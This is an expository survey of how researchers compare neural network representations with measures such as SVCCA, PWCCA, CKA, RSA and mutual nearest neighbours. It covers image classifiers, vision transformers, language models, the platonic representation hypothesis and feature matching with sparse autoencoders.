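From 2017, researchers used these measures to study how image classifiers learn and how similar two classifiers are. Because nobody knew the right answers in advance, the most convincing findings are those supported by a second kind of evidence, such as how accuracy changes when researchers freeze or remove part of a network.

### Lower layers settle first

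Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10. A residual network, or ResNet, has skip connections, which add the input of a small group of layers to that group's output. Throughout training, they used SVCCA to compare each layer with every layer of the fully trained network. The layers nearest the input reached their final representations first, followed by the higher layers, except for the very top ones.

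Some of this ordering is unsurprising, because a layer's activations depend on the layers below it. While the second layer is still changing, the third receives changing inputs and will usually change too. But the layers could still have all settled together at the end of training, and instead the lower ones settled earlier.

Raghu and colleagues tested the idea with freeze training, which stops updating the layers one after another, from the bottom up, at evenly spaced points in training. In a ten-layer network, the third layer would stop learning 30% of the way through. This saves computation because frozen layers need no further updates. Freezing the lower layers should have reduced accuracy if they still had something important to learn. Instead, both networks were more accurate on new images, averaged over ten runs.

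Morcos and colleagues saw the same order in recurrent networks, and also found that directions within a layer settle at different times. Many were still changing when a network's accuracy had almost reached its final level. They picked the 100 directions that had changed least between an early point in training and the halfway point, and the 100 that had changed most. The first group stayed stable until the end of training, while the second soon had little similarity to its earlier state. They concluded that the second group was mostly noise, so they added weights to CCA.

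Later work replaced the fixed freezing schedule with one based on measurements. In *SmartFRZ* (2024), a layer is ready to freeze when its CKA with the same layer of a well-trained model stops changing. To reduce computation, the method uses these comparisons to train a predictor in advance, which then determines when to freeze a layer from the recent history of its weights. The evidence for language models is mixed. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) cites a 2024 replication that used CKA, but by ITDA's own measure, only the first two layers settled before training ended.

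### The directions that two seeds share

Using SVCCA to compare two copies of the same convolutional network, trained from different random seeds, gave 25 directions that nearly matched the accuracy of a full 512-neuron layer. The part of the layer that the two networks shared was therefore almost enough to classify the images.

Raghu and colleagues needed far more than 25 individual neurons to match the accuracy of 25 SVCCA directions, whether they chose the neurons at random or took the most active ones. Even 100 neurons chosen for their close relation to the top 20 directions did worse than those 20 directions, so each direction was spread over five or more neurons on average. Raghu and colleagues also used the directions to compress several consecutive top layers, in one case to 0.35 of their original size, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

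These results make a low average similarity score between two networks trained from different seeds less concerning. If most of a layer's directions contribute little to accuracy, the networks can differ in most directions and still share the important ones.

### True labels and shuffled labels

A large network can learn randomly assigned labels for its training images. The labels follow no rule, so the network has to memorize them and can't do well on new images. Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks that memorize resemble each other as much as networks that generalize, which learn real categories and can recognize new examples.

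Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. Every network reached nearly zero error on its training images. They then computed the PWCCA distance, which is 1 minus the PWCCA score, between each pair of networks at each layer.

In the early layers, all ten networks were about equally similar. Morcos and colleagues suggest that these layers detect simple features such as edges, which are useful whatever the labels are. In the later layers, the generalizing networks were much more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. Two memorizing networks were as different from each other as they were from a generalizing network, even though they had learned the same labels.

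The output layer shows why the choice of inputs matters. On the training images, the memorizing networks had nearly identical outputs because they had all learned to give the same answers. On test images, their outputs differed, while those of the generalizing networks were still similar.

Unweighted CCA and SVCCA showed the same broad difference between the groups as the main result, but gave larger distances in the early layers. Unweighted CCA did not show that the generalizing networks became more alike in the last two layers. Cosine and Euclidean distances between the raw activations showed no difference between the groups, as expected when the neurons have no common order.

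### Width, accuracy and learning rate

Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at different widths, from a quarter of the standard number of channels per layer to seven times that number. Wider networks were more alike after training, with the average PWCCA distance falling from about 0.47 in the narrowest to 0.28 in the widest. Before training, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so width alone does not explain the result. To avoid comparing layers of different sizes, they used 128 randomly chosen channels from the final layer of each network.

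This effect was expected from the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a large network learns well because it is likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. If so, wide networks would be more likely to contain the same lucky subnetwork. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the experiment did not include a search for the subnetworks.

Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA in networks with 4 to 4,096 channels per layer. As width grew, the similarity between networks trained from different seeds approached 1, levelling off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones.

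In the PWCCA experiment, wider networks were also more accurate. The correlation between PWCCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that the distance might predict accuracy on new images without a separate set of labelled images. The experiment doesn't justify this suggestion, because width varied across the groups and probably affected both distance and accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that, among networks of the same width, the more similar ones are more accurate.

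In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design with different seeds and learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step. The networks formed five clusters when compared by the PWCCA distance between their eighth layers. The clusters corresponded to the learning rates, and one was far from the other four. Many of the networks had similar test accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have separated them.

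These clusters have unusually good support from a test that uses no similarity measure. In an earlier study, Morcos and three other researchers deleted channels from the same kind of network, a few at a time, and recorded how quickly performance fell. Plotting that robustness against the error on new images also revealed clusters, which matched the PWCCA clusters almost perfectly. PWCCA had therefore detected a difference that also appears in the networks' behavior.

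### A second dataset and too many layers

Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with a hundred different classes. The early layers of networks trained on different datasets had similar representations, but the later layers did not. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the architecture alone does not explain the similarity. But the two datasets contain photographs collected in the same way, and networks trained on very different images might be less similar.

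In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues made a plain convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers.

| Depth | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% |
| Twice as deep | 95.0% |
| Four times | 93.2% |
| Eight times | 91.9% |

In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. To check whether these layers were doing anything useful, Kornblith and colleagues fitted a probe to each layer, a simple classifier trained to predict the image's class from the layer's activations. Probe accuracy rose from layer to layer in the shallower networks, but in the deepest one it stopped rising less than halfway through. The later layers therefore added almost nothing that a simple classifier could use, a conclusion that does not depend on CKA.

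The ResNets tested showed no such problem. In comparisons of networks of different depths, the extra layers of the deeper network fitted between those of the shallower one, as if they were intermediate steps in the same sequence.

### Blocks of near-identical layers

The repeated layers may have been an early case of a pattern that researchers soon studied in its own right. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many widths and depths, with ten seeds for each design. For each network they drew a heatmap, a square grid in which each cell's colour shows the linear CKA between two layers.

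In small networks the heatmap looked like a checkerboard, because activations recorded just after a skip connection resemble each other more than they resemble those recorded in between. As the networks became wider or deeper, a large bright square appeared, mostly in the later layers, because a long run of layers had nearly the same representation according to CKA. Nguyen and colleagues called this a block structure. It appeared for every random seed of the large networks they plotted, though its size and position varied. Wide networks without skip connections had it too.

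The blocks depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and used fewer training images, blocks appeared in networks that had shown none with the full dataset.

The bright squares appear because linear CKA gives more weight to large components. If the first principal component carries nearly all the variance in both layers, the score is close to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Inside the blocks, the first component carried most of the variance and changed little from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it before computing CKA, the blocks almost disappeared.

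Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the layers in a block were redundant. Probe accuracy improved little from the start of a block to its end. They also deleted groups of layers while leaving the skip connections in place, and accuracy barely fell when the deleted layers came from the middle stage of a network with a block. Networks without blocks lost more accuracy. A network with a block could therefore do without some of the block's layers, even though each layer applied a nonlinear function to its input.

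In networks trained from different random seeds, matching layers were fairly similar outside the blocks but highly dissimilar inside them, and each network's block was unique to it. This is puzzling because a component that carries most of a layer's variance should reflect something important about the data, and so should be similar in two networks trained on the same data.

### A few images behind the blocks

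Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, resolved the puzzle by measuring how far each test image lay along the dominant component. Most images lay close to zero, but a small group had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer ResNet, the images in this group all had blue backgrounds, while in another network that differed only in its random seed, they had white backgrounds.

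When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The outlying fifth input in the worked example had a similar effect on a small scale.

Further tests showed that background colour was the cause. Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole picture with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. Solid blue pictures activated the first network more strongly than the photographs had, but solid white ones did not. The second network showed the reverse. In networks trained on microscope slides of tissue, the dominant images had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

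Each network had picked up a real but simple property of the dataset, and the property depended on the seed. This explains why the dominant component was shared within a network but differed between networks.

The choice of kernel also affected the blocks. For a small network, heatmaps looked much the same with a linear kernel, an RBF kernel and a cosine kernel, which ignores the strength of the activations. For large networks, they looked quite different, and the linear kernel produced especially strong blocks. Without the dominant images, no kernel produced large blocks.

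Layers can keep changing during training after the heatmap of similarity between them has stabilized. In one network trained for 300 passes through the data, the heatmap looked almost finished after 20, but the representations inside the block, and the images that dominated them, kept changing until much later.

Nguyen and colleagues also prevented the blocks, without reducing accuracy, by adding a penalty during training whenever the first component carried more than 20% of a layer's variance. In a 218-layer network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 74.1% to 75.1%. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced the blocks, as did starting from a network already trained on other data. With the penalty or with pretraining, networks trained from different seeds also became more alike. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such changes can affect accuracy in other ways, so the small gains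 do not prove that blocks are harmful.

The 2022 study found that the bright squares, where CKA scores are near 1 across many layers, mostly reflect a small minority of images. The scores therefore do not show that those layers represent most images in nearly the same way. The evidence for redundant layers still holds because it came from probes and from deleting layers, not from CKA scores. Both studies examined large networks trained on small datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to language models trained on much more data.

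The blocks also limit the claim that wider networks are more alike. Kornblith and colleagues found CKA approaching 1 in very wide plain networks, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the widest ResNets differed strongly from one another inside their blocks. Both studies used linear CKA and CIFAR-10, so the difference in results may come from the architecture or the training procedure. The estimator may also have contributed, because only Nguyen and colleagues used a debiased one.

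### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring parts of an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, so its attention heads can combine information from distant patches even in the first layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared four vision transformers with two ResNets, most of them trained on a dataset of about 300 million images.

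In the heatmaps, a ResNet's layers fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between the lowest and highest layers. But in the transformers, similarity was high almost everywhere, even between the first and last layers.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found that the lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's highest layers were less similar to any part of the ResNet. The ResNet seems to need more layers to form representations like those in the transformer's early layers.

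In the transformer's first group of layers, some attention heads drew on nearby patches and others on distant ones. The output of the most local heads was the most similar to that of the lower ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as the heads attended to more distant patches. This fits the idea that early access to the whole image gives the transformer different features from the ResNet's.

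The high similarity between a transformer's own layers had another cause, its skip connections. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues trained transformers without skip connections at one point in the network. The layers before that point then had very little similarity to the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the point was in the middle. This is stronger evidence than the heatmap, because the researchers removed the suspected cause and the similarity fell.

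It also affects how to read the original pattern, because skip connections make neighbouring layers share part of their activity. If that part is large, linear CKA will be high even when each layer adds something new. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) makes a similar point by following individual features of a transformer across 12 layers and 120 passes through the training data, starting from layer 8 after the first pass. CKA captured the general trend, but features from that one layer developed in quite different ways.

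The contrast between the designs also depends on training data. When Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues trained their larger transformers only on ImageNet, a smaller collection of labelled photographs, the lower layers did not learn to attend to nearby patches, and the models performed much worse. In another test, training on 3% of the large collection gave the lower layers nearly the same representations as training on all of it, but the higher layers needed much more data. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) found that the match between ResNet and transformer layers changed considerably on small datasets. In one case, the transformer needed more layers than before to reach the same representations as the ResNet. The correspondence Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues reported therefore describes models trained on a great deal of data, not the two architectures in general.

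### Individual differences between seeds

The most direct study of random seeds, *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020), used RSA to examine whether neuroscientists can safely use a single trained network as a model of the brain. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the founders of RSA, was a co-author.

Mehrer and colleagues trained ten nine-layer convolutional networks (All-CNN-C) on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. All ten classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of test images correctly. For each layer, they used correlation distance to compute a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) from 1,000 test images, then compared the RDMs of every pair of networks. Their score, called representational consistency, is the squared Pearson correlation between two RDMs, which is the share of variance they have in common.

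The networks agreed closely in the first layer, but consistency fell with depth, to 44% in the last layer. Because consistency is a squared correlation, it looks lower than many published RSA scores; 44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. Still, networks trained from different seeds differed about as much as networks trained on entirely separate photographs of the same classes. In a second design, All-CNN-7, consistency fell only to 71%. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier that the researchers retrained on ImageNet, consistency fell to 62% at its lowest, then rose to 84% in the layer before the output.

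The 1998 study of colour-sorting networks had left open whether networks share only the grouping of inputs or also the arrangement within each group. Mehrer and colleagues measured the two separately. When they compared only the average activity for each of the ten classes, consistency in the last layer was 88%. When they compared only images of the same class, consistency fell with depth about as much as the overall score had. Two networks therefore place the class of cats in much the same position relative to dogs and trucks, but arrange the individual cat images differently.

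Mehrer and colleagues tested whether the high consistency for the classes came from averaging over many images, which makes any measurement steadier. They assigned the images to ten random groups and averaged those instead, and the consistency was significantly lower than for the classes.

The pattern probably arises because training rewards a network for separating the classes but puts little constraint on how it arranges the images within each one. In line with this, layers that separated the classes more cleanly were less consistent between seeds (correlation −0.92). Consistency was also highest after the first pass through the training data, then declined as test accuracy rose (correlation −0.91).

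Morcos and colleagues had found that more accurate networks were more alike. The two results are compatible, because one compares finished networks of different widths and the other compares stages in the training of a single design. Together, they show that better networks don't always have more similar representations.

Mehrer and colleagues reduced the differences with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. At a dropout rate of 60%, consistency in the last layer rose from 44% to 64.7%. It reached 67.8% when they also applied dropout during testing and averaged ten RDMs for each network. At a dropout rate of 80%, the class averages became less consistent and overall consistency fell again.

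Mehrer and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists treat networks like experimental subjects and study several at a time. That isn't always possible, because many published networks exist in only one version. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, which compares many networks with recordings from macaque visual area V4, acknowledges this limitation but argues that early to middle layers predicted the recordings best, and that networks trained from different random seeds differ less in those layers. For AlexNet, the best layer was the third, where Mehrer and colleagues had found a consistency above 95%.

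### Do seeds agree?

These studies seem to give conflicting answers to the question of whether two networks that differ only in seed learn the same representations.

| Study | Measure | Where seeds agree | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, 2017 | SVCCA | A few directions that nearly suffice for classification | Intermediate layers as a whole |
| Morcos and colleagues, 2018 | PWCCA | Early layers, and more in wide networks | Later layers |
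| Kornblith and colleagues, 2019 | Linear CKA | Large principal components | Small principal components |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2020 | Linear CKA | Layers outside blocks | Layers inside blocks |
| Mehrer and colleagues, 2020 | RSA, correlation distance | Early layers and class averages | Images within a class |

Kornblith and colleagues took the earlier results, including a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues that matched subsets of neurons, to suggest that networks trained from different random seeds have little in common in their intermediate layers. They attributed this apparent lack of similarity to the measures, because CKA could pair the corresponding layers of two such networks and the CCA methods mostly could not. But a measure can pair layers correctly without giving them high scores, as long as it scores the right pair above all the wrong ones.

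The sharpest contrast is between Kornblith and colleagues, who stress agreement between networks, and Mehrer and colleagues, who stress differences. Both trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, and Kornblith and colleagues based their design on All-CNN-C, the architecture Mehrer and colleagues used. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from what each group measured. Linear CKA mostly reflects the largest components, while correlation distance gives finer differences more influence. In a single set of networks, Mehrer and colleagues found 44% consistency in the last layer with correlation distance and 74% with Euclidean distance.

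The two studies' more detailed results agree quite well. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in the layer before the output, networks trained from two different random seeds shared a space of only about ten dimensions, close to the number of classes in CIFAR-10, which is ten. Mehrer and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds were most alike in their average representations of those ten classes. Both results suggest that such networks are similar in how they represent the relationships between classes and much less similar in the rest of their representations.

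The choice of measure can't explain every difference, though. Nguyen and colleagues used linear CKA throughout and found that small networks trained from different seeds had similar representations, while large ones did not. Responses to the pictures of solid colour confirmed part of this without a similarity score, since one network responded strongly to blue and the same network trained from another seed responded strongly to white.

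*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) varied the training history instead of the seed. For each of 20 seeds, it compared two networks with different histories after giving both the same further 10,000 training updates. The networks' behaviour converged quickly, and by the end their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5% and they disagreed on only 2.74% of predictions. Their representations were still measurably different, with an average difference score of 0.153 (95% confidence interval 0.144 to 0.164), where zero would mean that no trace of the different histories was left.

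## Comparisons of large models and of their features

Most of the networks in the studies above were image classifiers. The platonic representation hypothesis (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is much broader. It states that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different objectives and learn from different data, such as only images or only text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the objects.

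Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect the representations of different models to converge. Few representations work for many tasks at once, so models that do more tasks have fewer possible representations. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about an idealized learner that has to tell which observations tend to occur together. In the best solution, the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these statistics are the same for pictures and text, so a learner of either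 kind ends up with the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't match one to one, and ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, a researcher needs images with captions, so that row 17 of one matrix is a photograph and row 17 of the other is its description. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 such pairs from Wikipedia and a measure called mutual nearest neighbours:

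1. Run the images through the vision model and the captions through the language model. At each layer, record one row per item. For the language model, this is the average over the caption's tokens.
2. Cut off extreme activations at the 95th percentile and scale every row to length 1.
3. For each item, list the *k* nearest images in the vision model and the *k* nearest captions in the language model, with *k* = 10.
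4. Count the items that appear on both lists, divide by *k*, and average over all 1,024 items.
5. Do this for every pair of layers and report the highest score.

The score ignores the neighbours' distances and their order within each list. In the worked example with four inputs, the nearest neighbour of a is b in *X* and c in *Z*, and the other inputs follow the same pattern, so the score for *k* = 1 is 0. For *k* = 2, both lists for a contain b and c, and the score is 1. The choice of *k* therefore determines how fine the comparison is.

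Huh and colleagues first tried CKA but found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. They considered it too strict for their purpose because it also counts the similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues then compared three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision transformers of several sizes and training methods. Language models that predicted text better had higher similarity scores with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Scores were also higher for CLIP, a vision model that learns from captions, and for more detailed captions.

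The scores reached only 0.16. That is far above chance, since each list holds 10 of the 1,023 other items and two unrelated models would therefore score about 0.01. Still, two models with a score of 0.16 share fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

### Calibrating the scores

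*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models don't become more alike. Wider layers raise the scores of unrelated representations on CKA and similar measures. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs is more likely to be high by chance.

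Their correction shuffles the captions, so that images no longer go with their own descriptions, and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance. If *τ* is the score that only 5% of them exceed, the calibrated score is

*s*_cal = max( (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0 ).

For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if *τ* is 0.1 but only 0.17 if *τ* is 0.4. A perfect score remains 1.

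Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024-item design. The table shows how strongly each measure's scores correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

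After calibration, the trend in shared neighbours remained, but the trend in overall geometry mostly disappeared. The distances between neighbours didn't match across models either, as CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on short distances, showed no alignment. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which items are near which. They regard it as a refinement, because two models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

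Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed the CKA trend. The threshold for a maximum over layers closely follows the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which can grow faster with model size than the real score does. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four model families.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
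|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues used a debiased estimate of CKA, which has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four model families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The evidence for it is limited because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each contributed only three model sizes.

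Their results also weaken the case for shared neighbours. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the trend was 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours and 0.70 for CKA, after subtracting the chance level. When they scaled the rows to length 1 without first cutting off extreme activations, the trends became −0.92 and −1.00. The neighbour trend therefore holds after the correction for chance, but in this family it depends on cutting off extreme activations, a preprocessing step that few readers would notice.

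Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA, including the debiased ones, is completely free of bias. They also note that shuffling guards against overconfident claims but doesn't remove the bias from sampling few inputs or neurons.

### Coarse and fine agreement

With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of the collection. The closest match to a photograph of a car may be a different kind of vehicle because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The score between a vision model (DINOv2) and a language model (OpenLLaMA) fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

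The score between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew when the neighbour lists always covered the nearest 1% of items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also regard the "local" agreement that remained after calibration as coarse, because it was measured over the nearest 1%.

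Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection with a fixed *k* is a harder test, so at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale. They measured how fast the score fell for different kinds of pairs, using up to 16,384 images. Each doubling of the collection cut the typical score by about a third between vision and language models, and by about 14% between two vision models. The score for unrelated models would halve. For language models that differed only in seed, it fell by less than 1%. A large collection therefore doesn't force the score down, and the rate of decline gives information about the pair.

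Koepke and colleagues found the same split between coarse and fine structure with other measures, using photographs from ImageNet and long computer-generated captions. Vision and language models were 83–92% as similar as two vision models were to each other when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as similar when measured by RSA with rank correlation. This gap would be expected if the agreement lies in the largest components, which dominate linear CKA. The RSA score was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three components of each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same type agreed on the small components, so these were not just noise.

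Gröger and colleagues examined whether similarity increases with capability, and the high CKA here doesn't contradict their result. Two kinds of model can have similar large components at every size without becoming more alike as they grow.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers evidence for shared structure beyond neighbour lists. It compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the smallest total link length, and reports that the trees of larger models overlap more. When the lengths of shared links also had to match to within 0.01, only about 5% of the agreement remained. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by a vision and a language model join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees provide little information about global structure beyond what a neighbour list provides.

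### Newer models, better captions and other tokens

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the original trend held for newer models by comparing 55 language models with DINOv2. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the models that outperformed Llama-3-70B, the strongest in the 2024 study, did not follow the trend. Their alignment with vision levelled off, and the line fitted to the older models predicted their alignment less accurately than their own average did. The trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction.

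Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this levelling off to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with a newer vision model, DINOv3, and correlated the alignment scores with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.26 for short synthetic captions, 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality mattered more than length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematical word problems, which have little to do with what things look like.

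Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same type. The separately trained vision and language models also scored higher than the image and text halves of CLIP, even though CLIP is trained to match images with captions. A high neighbour score therefore does not mean that models can translate between pictures and words.

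Factors other than size can also raise the score. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on texts that accompany web images, scored 0.184 against vision models. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the ordinary language models in that comparison, scored 0.154 with more than 600 times as many parameters.

The score also depends on which tokens represent the caption. Huh and colleagues found no strong signal when they used only the last token of each caption, so they averaged over all its tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in each caption, and recorded its activations while it wrote 128 tokens in reply. The debiased CKA between its final layer and that of DINOv2 was 0.184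 when they averaged over the prompt and 0.410 when they averaged over the reply.

The model and the captions were the same in both cases, so a language model's level of alignment with vision depends on what the model is doing when a researcher records its activations. Wang and colleagues used a debiased score and didn't search for the best layer, so the two effects that Gröger and colleagues identified probably don't explain the difference. Averaging may explain some of it, since they warn that it can distort the alignment of unrelated representations. But averaging over the prompt tokens didn't improve on the best single tokens.

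Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found that networks that did better on new data were not always more alike, in both linear and nonlinear cases. They trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. Cleaner data made the networks more alike, but more data did not always do so. For a simple linear network with equal amounts of signal and noise, their formula gives a correlation between the two learned representations of 0.17 with half as many examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.5 with twice as many. Alignment is lowest near the point where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly.

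### From whole layers to features

The platonic hypothesis is about how models arrange their inputs, while the universality hypothesis from *Zoom In* is about whether models have analogous features and circuits. A feature responds to something recognizable, such as car wheels, and a circuit is a group of features joined by weights. Two layers could have a high CKA score even if none of these parts match.

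Single neurons are poorly suited to testing this in language models, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on the activations of one layer. The autoencoder turns the layer's activations *x* into a much longer list of features, *h* = *σ*(*Wx* + *b*), where *σ* is a nonlinear function, and then rebuilds the activations as *W*′*h*. For example, a layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations, and its autoencoder has 16,384 features. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes having many features active at once, so each feature tends to respond to one concept. Each column of *W*′ is one feature's direction in activation space.

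Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether these directions have a similar arrangement in different models. They used SVCCA and RSA, but each row of their matrices was a feature's direction instead of a response to an input. Inputs come already paired, while features do not, so the features had to be matched first:

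1. Run the same text through both models, about 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models.
2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly across tokens.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activate each feature most.
4. Where several features have the same partner, discard the duplicates. About 10–30% of the pairs usually remain after all the filtering.
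5. Put the directions of the paired features in matching rows, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
6. Pair the features at random, many times if possible, to see what scores arise without a real match.

| Models and layers | Features | Measure | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (11), Gemma-2-9B (21) | All remaining | SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-2-2B (11), Gemma-2-9B (21) | All remaining | RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
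| Pythia-70m (3), Pythia-160m (5) | 228 about time | SVCCA | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-70m (3), Pythia-160m (5) | 24 about emotions | SVCCA | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-1-2B (12), Gemma-2-2B (14) | 21 about countries | SVCCA | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Middle layers matched best, and the first layer never matched better than chance. The result for countries in the two Gemma models was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Random pairs scored higher in the small groups, so the 0.83 for 24 emotion features is weaker evidence of a match than it seems when compared with the 0.70 for a whole layer.

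The scores are far above the random baseline, which is good evidence that the matched features have related arrangements, but they describe only a selected minority of the features. Lan and colleagues report that discarding the pairs for punctuation and similar tokens raised the scores considerably. For two closely related versions of Llama 3, they kept only 7% of the pairs at layer 25, and SVCCA was 0.3. Comparison with a random pairing of the same features shows that the matching matters, but not how similar the two full sets of features are. The models in each comparison also had to divide text into the same tokens, so most pairs of models came from the same family.

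RSA is more sensitive to stretching than SVCCA, and its scores were much lower throughout. The matched features may therefore span similar spaces even though the distances between them differ considerably. If so, a researcher moving a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) from one model to another might have to fit a more flexible linear map than a rotation.

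### Layer scores, feature matches and crosscoders

A whole-layer score is quick to compute and needs no decision about what counts as a feature. It suits broad questions, such as which layers of two models correspond. But a CKA of 0.95 is little help to someone who has found a feature for refusing harmful requests in one model and wants to find it in the next. If the feature accounts for very little of the layer's variance, it hardly affects the score.

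Matching two models' features one by one identifies candidate pairs and features that have no partner. Lan and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders learn many features peculiar to themselves, so a missing partner may be due to the autoencoder instead of the model. Good individual matches also don't guarantee that the features are arranged similarly in the two models. In one comparison, the paired features had a fairly high average correlation of about 0.6, but the SVCCA score was 0.03.

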